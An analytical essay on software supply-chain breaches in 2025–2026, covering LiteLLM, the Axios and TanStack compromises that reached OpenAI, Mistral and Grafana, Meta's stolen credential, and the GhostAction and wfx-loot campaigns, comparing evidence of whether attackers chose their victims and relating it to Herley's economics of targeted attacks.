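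Wiz put the number of downloads of the malicious version, 1.107.0, at about 49,000. A single company's CI jobs can download a package hundreds of times a day, so this is not a count of users, though it is often repeated as "tens of thousands of users". Socket estimates that LiteLLM has 23 million downloads a week, which would be around 237,000 while 1.107.0 was on PyPI. So perhaps a fifth of those downloads were of the malicious version, and most of the rest were presumably by users who had pinned an older one. Wiz's figure does not include Docker images.

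### Was LiteLLM chosen?

In March, researchers disagreed about whether the attackers chose LiteLLM deliberately. Trend Micro concluded that the campaign did not specifically target AI infrastructure and that LiteLLM was collateral damage. In ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise*, Kiran Raj of Endor Labs said "the pattern is deliberate", because Trivy, Checkmarx's scanner and LiteLLM all run where valuable credentials are likely to be.

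They may both be right about different stages. There is no sign that TeamPCP broke into Trivy to reach LiteLLM. But once it had LiteLLM's credentials, it set up a domain in LiteLLM's name, put malicious code in the file that runs the proxy, and used a maintainer's account to suppress warnings about the attack. According to Proulx, 70 of BerriAI's private repositories were also exposed through that account within minutes. This work was specific to one victim, and the name in the malicious code puts it in the first grade of evidence. Nobody outside the group knows how much choice it had. Picking LiteLLM would be strong evidence of what the attackers wanted if the Trivy haul included publishing tokens for a hundred popular Python packages, but much weaker evidence if it included only two, because they may have just taken the bigger one.

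Such breaches are hard to contain because when one exposes a supplier, the attackers notice that the supplier has many users of its own and use it to start the next mass breach. LiteLLM had already come close to this in September 2025, when the GhostAction campaign stole the publishing token of FastUUID, a package that LiteLLM depends on. OpenNET's *В ходе атаки GhostAction скомпрометировано 817 репозиториев на GitHub* reports that defenders noticed before anyone used the token.

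As far as anyone has shown, the October attack did not begin with a mass breach, and there is stronger evidence that the attacker chose the victim deliberately. The attacker spent eleven days inside one company, wrote workflows that referred to its secrets by name and created a repository that imitated one of the company's own. An intruder who only wanted BerriAI's code or money could have stopped on 10 October with the owner's token. This attacker collected two more tokens to publish a release, which makes sense only if the target was LiteLLM's users.

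It is harder to say whether the attacker went looking for LiteLLM or happened on the key. Criminals constantly search public code for leaked passwords and usually find them quickly. This key lay unused for 136 days, so it seems more likely that a person found it while reading LiteLLM's repositories, especially since an automated search might not have recognised the experimental platform it opened. But somebody could have found it in May and sold it months later. LiteLLM's access logs for the platform might show whether anyone had tried the key before October.

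The only evidence that the attacker chose among the people who installed 1.107.0 is what the attacker did with their Amazon keys. Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that about four and a half hours after the upload, the attacker was testing stolen logins to see which AI models each account could use. Wiz connected this with "LLMjacking", in which criminals run AI models on other people's accounts and leave them with the bill. The attacker was therefore sorting victims by what their accounts could run, so a dental software firm with access to an expensive model would have been worth more than a famous company without it.

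## OpenAI, Mistral AI and Meta, 2026: AI companies among the victims

Companies that train AI models install the same free packages as other software developers, and in the spring of 2026 malicious packages got into OpenAI and the French company Mistral AI. OpenAI had to replace the certificate for its Mac programs twice in two months, and a criminal group offered to sell what it said was Mistral AI's source code. In October, Meta disclosed that someone had used an employee's stolen credential to copy code from its GitHub repositories, though no public evidence connects that theft with a malicious package.

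Outside researchers' analysis of the packages provides good independent evidence of what the malware looked for and how far it spread. Almost all the evidence of what the attackers took from each company comes from the company's own statements.

### The Mac signing job that ran Axios

Axios is a JavaScript library that programs use to fetch data over the web. On 31 March 2026, attackers released a malicious version, 1.14.1. The Hacker News attributes the compromise to UNC1069, a North Korean hacking group. A GitHub Actions workflow at OpenAI downloaded and ran that version. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), the workflow was part of the process for signing the company's Mac programs: ChatGPT Desktop, Atlas and two versions of its coding tool, Codex.

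The workflow had access to the signing certificate and to what OpenAI calls notarization material, presumably the login details for submitting programs to Apple. Notarization is Apple's automatic malware check, and by default macOS blocks downloaded programs that haven't passed it. A thief with both could have passed off malware as an OpenAI program if the malware got through Apple's check.

OpenAI thinks the malware probably did not get the certificate, mainly because of when the malicious code ran and when the job received the certificate. If Axios ran and stopped before the certificate arrived, there was nothing to steal. But malware that keeps running in the background can steal a secret that arrives later, and OpenAI published no timings, so outsiders can't check its conclusion. OpenAI treated the certificate as compromised anyway and replaced it.

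If OpenAI is right about the order, that is also weak evidence that the attackers had not specifically targeted OpenAI. Someone who wanted the certificate and had studied the job would probably have written code that waited for the certificate.

OpenAI hired an outside forensics firm, which it did not name. The company reported no evidence that anyone had accessed user data, compromised its systems or intellectual property, or altered its software. It also said the incident did not affect passwords, API keys or its programs for other platforms.

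OpenAI could check for misuse better than HashiCorp could after the Codecov breach, because a forged Mac program also needs Apple's approval, called notarization, to open normally. OpenAI reviewed every notarization that involved the exposed material and found none that were unexpected. A forger could still have skipped notarization and hoped that the victim would click past the warnings.

This extra barrier also explains why OpenAI waited until 8 May, four weeks after its announcement, to revoke the old certificate. OpenAI had already arranged to stop new notarizations with that certificate, and revoking it immediately could have prevented customers from installing the company's genuine programs.

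OpenAI blamed its own configuration for the incident. The workflow loaded an action by a movable tag instead of a commit hash. It also lacked a minimumReleaseAge, a setting that makes a package manager ignore new versions until they reach a chosen age.

The outside findings cover the spread of the malicious Axios version, not what happened at OpenAI. SecurityWeek reported that the security company Huntress had found evidence of compromise on 135 machines, and that the total number of affected users was unclear. On this evidence, OpenAI was an incidental victim that happened to run an unusually valuable job while the malicious version was available.

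### How TanStack's CI published the malware

The May attack started with TanStack, a collection of free libraries for building user interfaces. TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* puts TanStack's downloads at more than 177 million a week.

According to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026), which summarises the project's post-mortem, an attacker opened a pull request on 10 May from a renamed copy of the TanStack Router repository. TanStack used pull_request_target, the trigger that had exposed the SpotBugs token in 2024, so its workflows ran the attacker's code with elevated permissions. That code put malicious files into the repository's cache, where CI jobs keep files for later jobs to reuse. On 11 May, maintainers merged unrelated changes, and the release workflow loaded the malicious files from the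 cache. During the tests, the malware took a temporary token from the runner's memory that lets a workflow publish to npm without a stored password. Between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC, the malware used it to publish 84 malicious versions of 42 packages, two for each package.

TanStack stressed that nobody had tricked a maintainer or stolen a maintainer's password or token. The token's short lifetime didn't stop the attack, because the malware needed only six minutes. Outside researchers noticed the malicious versions within about 20 minutes. TanStack acknowledged that the attack could have gone unnoticed for far longer if the malware hadn't accidentally broken some tests.

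When someone installed one of these versions, the malware collected cloud keys, GitHub credentials and SSH keys from the machine. It then looked for other packages the victim maintained and published infected versions of them. This worm became known as Mini Shai-Hulud. SafeDep's *Mass Supply Chain Attack Hits TanStack, Mistral AI npm and PyPI Packages* counts 404 malicious versions across more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages.

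TeamPCP, the group that had attacked Trivy and LiteLLM in March, claimed a series of victims from the campaign. The security company Hunt.io supported the claim by tracing the malware's server to a block of internet addresses that also appeared in the March attacks. It told The Hacker News that the server had been running since November 2025. The group had therefore prepared for months, though not necessarily for any particular victim.

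### Two employee devices at OpenAI

The worm infected two OpenAI employees' devices. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), published on 13 May, describes unauthorised access to some of the internal code repositories that those employees could open. OpenAI said the attackers had taken "limited credential material" from the repositories but no other information or code. It did not say how many repositories were involved or what the stolen credentials gave access to.

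Those repositories included OpenAI's signing certificates, which were therefore exposed. The main text of OpenAI's statement lists certificates for iOS, macOS and Windows, and the questions and answers add Android. A person or a program had used the two employees' access, but OpenAI did not say whether the certificates were among the credentials taken, only that it was replacing them as a precaution. It found no misuse of the stolen credentials and no later intrusion.

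The Mac certificate exposed in May was apparently issued by OpenAI after the Axios incident. The second certificate replacement affects programs newer than the first ones signed with the April certificate. OpenAI had planned to finish revoking the old certificate on 8 May, three days before the TanStack attack.

Mac users had until 12 June to update, and Windows and iOS users did not have to do anything. OpenAI again checked the notarization records for programs it had not made. Notarization is an Apple process, so checking those records could not reveal a file signed with the Windows or Android key. OpenAI said more generally that it had found no malicious software signed with any of its certificates. It also said it had found no evidence that the attack had compromised user data, production systems or intellectual property, or altered its software. Customers' passwords and API keys were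 not affected.

After the Axios incident, OpenAI sped up work on several controls, including minimumReleaseAge and software that checks where new packages come from. It was still introducing them in phases when the TanStack attack came, 41 days after the malicious Axios version. OpenAI confirmed that the two devices did not yet have the settings that would have blocked the download.

The waiting period was probably the more useful of the two protections. Researchers found the malicious versions so quickly that even a one-day delay would probably have kept them off the devices. A check on origin might have passed them, because TanStack's genuine pipeline had published them. GitLab, another code-hosting company, describes them in its vulnerability database as malware published "under a trusted identity".

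### The credential that Grafana Labs missed

OpenAI published its statement two days after the infection, which was early to conclude that nothing further had happened. Grafana Labs, which makes software for monitoring computer systems, could have made a similar statement that day but would soon have had to withdraw it.

Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) gives the sequence, in UTC:

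- **11 May, 19:21**: The malware runs on Grafana's CI machines, a minute after the first malicious TanStack release, and leaks credentials. Grafana replaces all of them, it believes, but misses one.
- **14 May, 07:21**: An attacker uses the missed credential, which belongs to an automated account, to make a malicious change to Grafana's code.
- **14 May, 13:28**: The attacker starts copying repositories and eventually takes the whole collection.
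- **15 May, 20:57**: The attacker publishes a ransom demand.
- **16 May, 08:30**: Grafana's security team learns of the demand.

Grafana refused to pay. The incident-response firm Mandiant later found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the code that Grafana delivers to users.

The automatic theft took a minute, but nobody is known to have used the missed credential for another sixty hours. The second stage may also have involved different people. In its timeline, Grafana refers to the "Shai Hulud threat actors" who leaked the credential and a "data extortion threat actor" who published the demand. Similarly, Lapsus$ claimed the Mercor breach after TeamPCP had attacked LiteLLM.

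None of this shows that OpenAI also missed a credential. It had two infected devices to deal with rather than a set of CI machines, and it reported replacing all the credentials in the affected repositories, though Grafana had also thought its replacement was complete.

### Mistral's packages and the $25,000 offer

Mistral first appeared in the campaign when the worm released malicious versions of its SDK packages, the ready-made code customers use to connect their programs to Mistral's models. Mistral (2026) attributed the releases to "an automated worm" and said its investigation had found one affected developer device and no impact on its global infrastructure.

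The npm versions went online at 22:45 UTC on 11 May, less than three and a half hours after the first malicious TanStack release, according to GitLab's *GHSA-jgg6-4rpr-wfh7* (2026). Their installation script called a file that did not exist, so the malware never ran. An attacker who had chosen Mistral and prepared for it would probably have noticed this mistake, but a worm that copies itself into every package it can reach could easily make it.

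The malware in the PyPI version, 2.4.6, did work, at least on Linux, where it started as soon as a program loaded the package. GitLab's *GHSA-wx9m-wx4f-4cmg* (2026) records that Mistral's repository had no matching code change or release run for this version, and that the upload bypassed the company's normal release pipeline. The attackers therefore probably had a credential that could publish to PyPI directly, whereas at TanStack they had needed to take over the pipeline. Mistral had removed the malicious versions from both registries by the early morning of 12 May.

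TeamPCP then advertised about 5 GB of what it said was Mistral's internal source code. It wanted $25,000 from a single buyer and said Mistral could pay the same amount to have the files destroyed. It threatened to publish them for free if nobody paid within a week. ForkLog puts the number of repositories at nearly 450, and Hackread's *TeamPCP Claims Sale of Mistral AI Repositories Amid Mini Shai-Hulud Attack* says the advertised files related to projects for training and running AI models. When Hackread published its report, no public evidence confirmed that the files were genuine.

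Mistral confirmed to the news site BleepingComputer that its code-management system had been compromised, ForkLog reports, and acknowledged that the attack had contaminated its SDKs. It also said that its core systems and user data were unaffected, according to TechRadar. TechRadar notes in its headline that Mistral did not confirm what data was involved, but states as fact that the hackers stole 450 repositories. Mistral's confirmation makes a theft of code plausible, but the claims about how much was stolen and what it contained come from the sellers.

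The statement and the advisory are hard to reconcile unless Mistral does not count its code-management system as infrastructure. Readers of the advisory alone would have learned about one device and some bad packages, but not that an intruder might have reached the company's source code.

If the 5 GB figure is right, the files did not contain the weights of a large model, which may partly explain the low price. Even a model with seven billion weights, small by 2026 standards, takes up 14 GB at the usual two bytes per weight.

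TeamPCP seems to have offered for sale any well-known company's code that it could get, so the offer itself does not show a special interest in AI. According to ITPro's *GitHub internal repositories exfiltrated via malicious VS Code extension*, the group offered GitHub's own code on similar terms, for $50,000. It claimed to have about 3,800 of GitHub's repositories, and GitHub said this number was consistent with its investigation so far.

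### Meta's stolen credential

In October 2026, a few weeks after detecting its breach, Meta began notifying about 1,500 people, most of them employees in the United States, that attackers had taken their personal information. According to Cybernews' *Personal data stolen from Meta’s GitHub*, the attackers used an employee's stolen credential to enter Meta's GitHub repositories and took mainly business data, including code for some of the company's products.

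Meta said that personal information made up 1 per cent of the stolen data and that employees had uploaded it by mistake, against company policy. Mercari had made the same discovery about its own repositories after the Codecov breach. Meta added that much of what looked like personal information was synthetic or anonymised test data. It replaced the secrets it found in the affected repositories, which implies that the attackers could have read them. It did not report whether anyone had used them.

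Meta also said that its internal systems "were not breached", which can be true only if Meta does not count its GitHub repositories as internal systems. Like Mistral's statement about its infrastructure, this offers reassurance about the company's servers but little information about its code.

Meta has not said who was responsible or what kinds of personal data they took, according to ENTER.CO's *Meta investiga un ataque a GitHub que expuso código y datos personales*. The reports do not explain how the attackers got the credential, which could have come from an infected laptop, a fake login page or one of the year's mass breaches. ENTER.CO also mentions the breach in an article on GhostAction, a campaign that used stolen GitHub credentials that autumn, but does not claim the two are connected. Because the source of the credential is unknown, this may not have been a mass breach.

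Meta said that its investigation with GitHub had found no evidence that the attackers specifically targeted its data. Nigam, in *Meta confirms GitHub data breach, hackers expose personal information of 1500 employees*, reports this as a finding that the hackers "probably were not targeting Meta", which is a stronger claim. GitHub would have been able to see, for example, whether the same machines had logged in with other companies' credentials. Such logins would support Nigam's claim, but neither company has described what was in the logs.

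### Were the AI companies picked out?

OpenAI, Mistral and Meta all suggested that attackers had not singled them out. OpenAI wrote that attackers were increasingly going after shared software "rather than any single company". AI companies have a reason to prefer this explanation, because customers and governments would worry more about an attacker who wanted their models. But outside findings on the Axios and TanStack attacks mostly support the companies' explanation.

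| Incident | What the company says | What outsiders found | Evidence of choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Axios | Certificate exposed but probably not taken | Signs of compromise on 135 machines | Only a famous name |
| OpenAI, TanStack | Two devices infected, limited credentials taken | A worm in more than 170 packages from many companies | Only a famous name |
| Mistral AI | One device infected, code-management system compromised | Malicious SDK releases, some of them broken | None for the infection, some for the extortion |
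| Meta | Credential stolen, code and personal data taken | No separate outside account | None, but the cause is unknown |

The worm reached many companies that do not train AI models. It infected 65 packages from UiPath, which sells office automation software, compared with 42 from TanStack. It also infected packages from OpenSearch, an open-source search engine.

The campaign infected only two PyPI packages, and both came from AI companies: Mistral and Guardrails AI, which makes software for checking language models' output. This is some evidence that the attackers targeted AI companies, but two is a very small sample. Python is also the usual language for AI work, so a random set of stolen PyPI credentials would often include some belonging to AI developers.

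As in its March campaign, TeamPCP treated machines in some countries differently. On those in Israel or Iran, the malware had a one-in-six chance of playing audio at full volume and then deleting every file it could access. According to The Hacker News, this suggests an intentional operation rather than an opportunistic one. The different treatment is good evidence that the group chose which countries to target for destruction, but not that it chose which companies to steal from. No published findings on the worm describe a check for OpenAI's or Mistral's name.

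It is harder to tell whether anyone singled out particular victims after the infections. Someone advertised Mistral's code and someone demanded money from Grafana, so people were clearly going through at least part of what the worm had collected. If they had wanted AI companies above all, OpenAI would have been the obvious place to start. The worm gave them access to some of OpenAI's internal repositories, but OpenAI says they took only credentials.

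OpenAI's quick response could explain this just as well as a lack of interest from the attackers. At Grafana, nobody began copying repositories until almost three days after the infection. By then, OpenAI had isolated its two devices and announced that it had replaced the affected credentials. If someone did try OpenAI's stolen credentials later that week, the failed logins should be in OpenAI's records or GitHub's.

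## GhostAction and wfx-loot, 2026: campaigns that took whatever they could reach

In the autumn of 2026, the attackers behind two campaigns, GhostAction and wfx-loot, used hijacked GitHub accounts to put secret-stealing code into tens of thousands of repositories. Each account let them modify every project its owner could, so they did not need to tamper with a shared tool. They seem to have taken whatever they found, even in projects nobody had touched for ten years.

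### GhostAction's October wave

GitGuardian, a company that looks for leaked secrets, discovered GhostAction in September 2025. The attackers had used 327 people's accounts to steal 3,325 secrets from 817 repositories (GitGuardian, 2025). They read each project's existing workflows to learn the names of its secrets, then added a workflow, disguised as a security check, that sent those secrets to their own server.

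GhostAction's attackers wrote workflows that requested secrets by name for hundreds of repositories, presumably with a script. The names alone are therefore weak evidence that an attacker studied a company or singled it out. The same is true of the workflows that named LiteLLM's secrets in October 2026, although that attacker's imitation of the company's repository is harder to explain as routine.

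The attackers had FastUUID's publishing token for three days in 2025 but released nothing, which GitGuardian took as a sign that the package was not their main target.

The campaign resumed in August 2026, and its largest wave came on 8 and 9 October. ENTER.CO gives GitGuardian's figures for that wave: about 1,900 hijacked accounts, more than 30,000 repositories belonging to some 3,000 users and organisations, and 3,174 secrets sought.

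GitGuardian counted 3,174 secrets that the malicious workflows requested in October, but it could not see what reached the attackers' server. The number stolen could be far lower, because GitHub began blocking the workflow on 9 October, and according to GitGuardian two later waves that month got nothing. In August and September, GitHub's approval rules had stopped most of the attempts, and 26 secrets leaked from 13 repositories. The October number could also be higher than 3,174, because that month's version searched each repository's whole history for keys that developers had committed and later deleted, and a count of requested names would not include those.

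The figures also suggest that the attackers cared little about what was in a repository. If GitGuardian counted every request separately, at least nine in ten of the 30,000 repositories had no named secret to steal. The attackers added their code to those repositories anyway, perhaps hoping to find something in the history.

The security company Socket examined two of the hijacked accounts and reached a similar conclusion. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports that Socket found the malicious workflow even in repositories that had been inactive for a decade. This suggested to Socket that the attackers had used automation to work through every repository they could access instead of picking busy or valuable ones.

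Uber appeared among the victims because one of these accounts belonged to the original author of an Uber project, who could still change it.

### What wfx-loot tested for

The second campaign began on Tuesday 10 November. The security company Aikido named it wfx-loot, after labels in the attacker's code. The attacker used 4,837 hijacked accounts to open almost identical pull requests in 61,764 repositories. Each pull request proposed a harmless file of notes. The attacker then added a secret-stealing program to some of those repositories.

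According to StepSecurity researchers quoted in Cybernews' *Large-scale attack pushes secret-stealing malware to 65K+ GitHub repos*, the pull requests did nothing by themselves but let the attacker confirm that a stolen token could write to the repository. The attacker apparently created a branch in the project itself, which requires write access that a stranger proposing a change would not have.

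Two companies' counts show how the numbers fell after the tests:

| What the attacker did | Public repositories | Counted by |
|---|---|---|
| Tested for write access | 61,764 | Aikido |
| Added the stealer | 8,093 | SafeDep |
| Ran the stealer and sent secrets out | At least 1,806 | Aikido |

The last figure comes from The Hacker News' *Attacker Used 4,837 Hijacked GitHub Accounts to Run a CI Secret Stealer* (2026). As Aikido kept looking, the count rose to 1,835 in TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories targeted in widespread attack* and to 1,970 in Cybernews' report. All three counts leave out private repositories, and SafeDep searched only the main branch of each public repository. The attacker usually reversed the change within minutes and deleted the records of the run, so many owners will have seen nothing unusual.

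GitHub's logs from 2022 showed a similar narrowing, but that attacker had looked up which organisations people belonged to. The wfx-loot attacker checked only whether an account could write to a repository. A student's abandoned homework and a bank's payment system would both pass that check.

Most of the later drop also seems to have had technical causes. According to The Hacker News, in most of the other repositories either the attacker pushed nothing after the test, or the stealer did not run because of the repository's settings or the account's permissions. The attacker even added workflows to some empty repositories, which have no code to steal but may have access to secrets that their organisation shares. The attacker could still have preferred certain owners. Testing this would require checking whether well-known organisations were more common among the 8,093 repositories than among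 the 61,764, counting only those where the account had the necessary permissions.

Aikido told Cybernews that the hijacked accounts included those of people at Fortune 100 companies and people with access to repositories of the US General Services Administration and the French government's beta.gouv.fr, but that this did not mean the stealer had run there. About a sixth of the test pull requests went to repositories that the account holder could change but did not own, so one contributor's hijacked account was enough to put a government agency on the list.

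The attacker also seems to have passed up a chance to reach more victims. Help Net Security's *Check your GitHub repos* reports that at least 50 of the hijacked users appear to publish packages. The stealer did get into a few published packages, but that happened because those projects publish new versions automatically, and Aikido thinks the attacker was mainly after CI secrets. TeamPCP, by contrast, had built a worm to exploit this kind of access.

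### Customers' AI keys

Both campaigns searched for OpenAI and Anthropic API keys, which identify the customer account to charge. Larkfield, the invented maker of dental booking software, might keep one in its CI so its tests can send sample questions to a model. A thief with that key can run models at Larkfield's expense and, depending on the key's permissions, might be able to read files Larkfield has stored with the provider.

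The key carries only a customer's rights, so it would not give the thief access to the laboratory's code repositories or model weights. A report that attackers stole a thousand OpenAI keys would therefore usually mean that a thousand customers were affected, not that OpenAI was breached. A theft from a laboratory's own repository could be more serious, mainly because the repository may also hold cloud keys or publishing tokens.

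AI keys seem unlikely to have been the main goal of the wfx-loot attack, because the stealer also took SSH keys, cloud logins, database settings and developers' command histories. *Атака вышла за пределы GitHub* ("The attack went beyond GitHub"), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, nevertheless puts them first in its headline as the reason for the attack. In GhostAction's August and September wave, GitGuardian counted 446 SSH keys and 218 Azure credentials among the items most sought, while keys to AI services came at the bottom of the list. By October the attackers were also searching repositories' histories for AI keys. These keys are easy to sell or use, whoever owns them, as the LLMjacking after LiteLLM's October release showed.

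### The same accounts in several hands

Aikido found that accounts from GhostAction's October wave were about 1,000 times more likely to appear in wfx-loot, according to a second iXBT article, *Хакеры захватили 4837 аккаунтов GitHub и внедрили похититель секретов в тысячи репозиториев* (2026). The share of GhostAction's victims who were hit twice could still be small, because a random account has only a tiny chance of appearing in wfx-loot. If Aikido compared them with all GitHub accounts, and there are 150 million of those, the ordinary chance would be about 3 in 100,000. A chance 1,000 times higher would be about 3 per cent, or around 60 of GhostAction's 1,900 accounts, which would still be far too many for coincidence.

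One attacker may have sold tokens to the other, or both may have bought from the same seller. A single attacker could also have run both campaigns, but Aikido thinks this is unlikely because the campaigns used different tools and servers.

The wfx-loot attacker put the stealer into GhostAction's malicious workflow in more than 100 repositories. This overlap is less revealing than it seems, because the attacker usually modified whatever workflow was already there, and nobody had removed GhostAction's. By 5 October, owners had cleaned up only 124 of the 772 repositories that GitGuardian was tracking. In 92 cases, GhostAction's attackers had redirected a workflow left over from 2025 to a new server. An owner who hasn't noticed a malicious file has probably not cancelled the stolen token either, so another attacker can use it.

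A third campaign, which Wiz calls Gheist, gives better evidence that tokens stolen in one breach get used in later attacks. Wiz traced it to more than 850 hijacked accounts, which the attackers used to plant code in every repository they could open. Infosecurity Magazine's *Gheist Attackers Stumble in Attempt to Abuse GitHub Tokens* reports that Wiz identified two sources for the tokens: malware that steals passwords from people's computers, and earlier mass breaches, including the one at Trivy in March, so some Trivy victims' tokens were still usable six months later.

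Other criminals were using Gheist's accounts at the same time. Help Net Security's *Private repos still leak secrets to Gheist, a stolen GitHub token campaign* (2026) reports that on 6 October, somebody used 391 accounts to rename about 1,461 repositories to look like pirated software. Of those accounts, 166 never appeared in Gheist's activity, so the other 225 did. GitGuardian also warns that stolen GitHub credentials circulate among several groups.

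The wfx-loot attacker had at least one other source. StepSecurity found that GitHub had issued some of the tokens to Fly.io, a company that runs customers' programs on its servers, when users connected their accounts. Fly.io reset all its connections to GitHub on 12 November but did not explain why in its notice, *GitHub connections reset* (2026). If somebody stole the tokens from Fly.io, this part of the campaign would resemble the Heroku theft of 2022, except that the thief used the tokens much less carefully.

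### Selection after the theft

Attackers who take everything they can reach can still search it later, or sell it to someone who will. Along with the secrets, the wfx-loot stealer copied each project's source code and last 100 commits, which would help a buyer work out whose secrets they were. It also tried to change victims' cloud settings so that access would survive a password change. In Amazon's cloud, for example, it altered permissions to accept any AWS account, which might let a buyer get in without the original thief's help.

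Larkfield could therefore be an incidental victim in November and a deliberate target in January, if a buyer searched the collection for medical records. The malware would contain no trace of that choice, but Larkfield's cloud logs would show an intruder ignoring the servers and going directly to the patient records.

There is evidence that thieves used what these broad campaigns collected, but less evidence that they were selective. Within days of GhostAction's discovery in 2025, developers told GitGuardian that someone was already exploiting their AWS keys and database credentials, though that could have been a script trying every key.

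Gheist comes closer to selective exploitation. Wiz saw the attackers go through the tokens of several employees and automated accounts within minutes at some large organisations, and copy private repositories. Hours later, somebody used cloud credentials from the same organisations to list the contents of their AWS secret stores. Wiz doesn't say how the intruders got those credentials. The attackers may have preferred large organisations, or they may have treated every victim alike and found more to copy at the large ones.

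A broad theft by TeamPCP had already led to a breach at GitHub in May. According to Help Net Security's *GitHub, Grafana Labs breaches traced back to TanStack supply chain compromise* (2026), the group's TanStack worm stole the GitHub credentials of a developer of Nx Console, an add-on for code editors. The attackers used them to release a malicious version, which the developers believe reached thousands of users. One of those users worked at GitHub, and through that employee the attackers copied the private repositories that TeamPCP offered for sale. There is no public evidence that they were targeting GitHub when they released the add-on.

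Secrets stolen by wfx-loot may have been used in a break-in on 12 November at Defang, whose service deploys customers' programs to their own cloud accounts, though only the date connects the two. Defang (2026) reports that the intruder first copied build credentials at 06:05 UTC, an hour and a half after the last commit in SafeDep's count. The intruder acted as a GitHub App that Defang kept for testing, which had more permissions than it needed. Twenty-one minutes after the first theft, the intruder got Defang's production credentials by labelling malicious code as a release, and by 08:10 had copied its main database.

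In its account, Defang does not mention wfx-loot or explain how the intruder gained control of the test app. The intruder's work was also more tailored to one company than anything in the wfx-loot script.

Whoever the intruder was, they now had information useful for choosing further victims. The database listed customers' GitHub usernames, their organisations and the names of private repositories they had connected. The stolen credentials also included a key that allowed changes to the code in those repositories, and it worked until Defang replaced it on 23 November. Defang says some of its logs are not detailed enough to rule out use of the credentials after 12 November. GitHub is helping Defang look for misuse, and GitHub's records may show whether anyone picked out particular customers from the list.

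## How the attackers chose: the cases compared

It is still unclear whether anyone used Defang's customer list to pick victims, but there is better evidence from other breaches that attackers chose their victims. The grades in the table run from 1 (the attack code names the victim) to 4 (the only evidence is a famous name among the victims). The last row adds a 2020 breach at SolarWinds, a maker of network-management software.

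| Case | Potential reach | Confirmed exposure | Singled out | When | What signalled value | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codecov, 2021 | Up to 29,000 customers | At least 7 named companies | Perhaps toolmakers and technology suppliers | After the theft, if at all | Perhaps the repository's address | 3, weak |
| Heroku and Travis CI, 2022 | Everyone who had connected GitHub to either | Dozens of organisations' code | Those dozens, including npm | After | Organisation names, then lists of private repositories | 2 |
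| CircleCI, 2022–2023 | Over a million users | Fewer than 5 reported intrusions | Perhaps cryptocurrency firms | After | Presumably a link to cryptocurrency | 3 |
| tj-actions, 2025 | Over 23,000 repositories | 218 repositories | Coinbase | Before | The company and its agentkit toolkit | 1 |
| Trivy and LiteLLM, March 2026 | All users of either tool | About 2,500 organisations | LiteLLM, perhaps Mercor | After the Trivy theft | LiteLLM's many users, Mercor's customers | 1 for LiteLLM, 4 for Mercor |
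| LiteLLM, October 2026 | About 49,000 downloads | Unknown | LiteLLM, then perhaps some of its users | Before, then after | Its users, then the AI models their accounts could run | 1 for LiteLLM |
| Axios and TanStack, 2026 | Anyone who installed them | 135 machines (Axios), over 170 packages (TanStack) | Nobody at first, perhaps Mistral and Grafana for extortion | After | Stolen source code | 4 |
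| GhostAction, October 2026 | Over 30,000 repositories | Unknown | None known | – | None beyond write access | None |
| wfx-loot, 2026 | 61,764 repositories | At least 1,970 repositories | None known | – | None beyond write access | None |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Up to 18,000 customers | Fewer than 100 customers | Most or all of those | After infection, before theft | Internal network names | 2 |

The reach figures count different things, so they can't be used to rank the breaches by size, but the timing of the attackers' choices is easier to compare. The attackers chose Coinbase before they took anything from it, and the October attacker chose LiteLLM before reaching its users. Most of the other known or suspected choices came after the attackers had gained access to many victims, when they could judge each victim by information that came with the access, often a name.

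### Why attackers select at all

A script can test thousands of stolen keys overnight, but somebody has to work out what an unfamiliar company's systems contain and what is worth taking, and a small group could not do that for 2,500 organisations. The intruder at Defang needed about two hours to get from the first credentials to the main database, and the October attacker spent eleven days inside LiteLLM.

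Stolen secrets also stop working, though few do so while the theft is unknown. Once it is public, customers start replacing them, and the attackers have to decide which customers to target first.

Each extra victim also raises the chance of discovery. Suppose each one has a 1 per cent chance of noticing the intruder and raising a general alarm. Attackers would then escape notice 96 per cent of the time if they entered four companies, but only 13 per cent of the time if they entered 200. A single alarm can end their access to every victim. GitHub uncovered the 2022 campaign because the attacker used one AWS key, and CircleCI first heard of its breach from one customer.

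Disclosure changes how much these reasons matter. Attackers have plenty of time but need to be quiet until a breach is disclosed, after which they have little left to hide and need to be quick. If Gil and colleagues are right about the order of events on 14 March 2025, the tj-actions attackers changed their behaviour accordingly, attacking everyone twenty minutes after Coinbase removed its workflow.

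### Herley's argument

In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research tries to explain why so many people neglect security and come to no harm. He compares two imaginary attackers. Carl runs scalable attacks, such as spam, where doubling the number of victims less than doubles the cost. Klara works on each victim individually, so twice as many victims cost her twice as much. In both cases, the reward is *N* × *Y* × *V*, where *N* is the number of people attacked, *Y* is the fraction of attacks that succeed, and *V* is the average value taken from each success.

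Carl can attack far more people than Klara for the same money. One documented spam campaign sent 350 million emails and brought in $2,800. If it only broke even, it also cost $2,800, and Klara could attack 386 people on that budget by spending an hour at the minimum wage on each. Carl's number of targets (*N*) is about 900,000 times hers, so to match his return, her success rate times the average value of a victim (*Y* × *V*) has to be about 900,000 times his.

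A better success rate is unlikely to be enough. In one experiment, personalised phishing emails fooled 72 per cent of people, 4.5 times the 16 per cent fooled by generic ones. Herley concedes that real mass attacks succeed much less often than the generic emails did, which gives a skilled attacker more room to improve on them. One greeting-card spam campaign infected about four machines per million messages. But if Klara takes the same things from the same sort of people as Carl, he will keep driving down the price of what she steals, while her costs stay the same.

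The attacker therefore needs richer victims. Herley argues that she can find them only if value is concentrated in a few victims and she can see which ones they are. Wealth is concentrated in this way, since fewer than 2 per cent of Americans have more than the average wealth. If value is spread evenly or is invisible, she can do no better than attack indiscriminately. Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* (2010) quotes Herley's summary from the talk: "Non-scalable attacks have to be selective attacks."

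### Does it fit the cases?

In a mass breach, the same attackers can act first as Carl, Herley's scalable attacker, and then as Klara, his targeted one. They tamper with one tool, which takes about the same effort however many people use it, and then work on a few of the victims individually. This puts Klara in a much better position than Herley assumed, because she already has access to the victims' systems.

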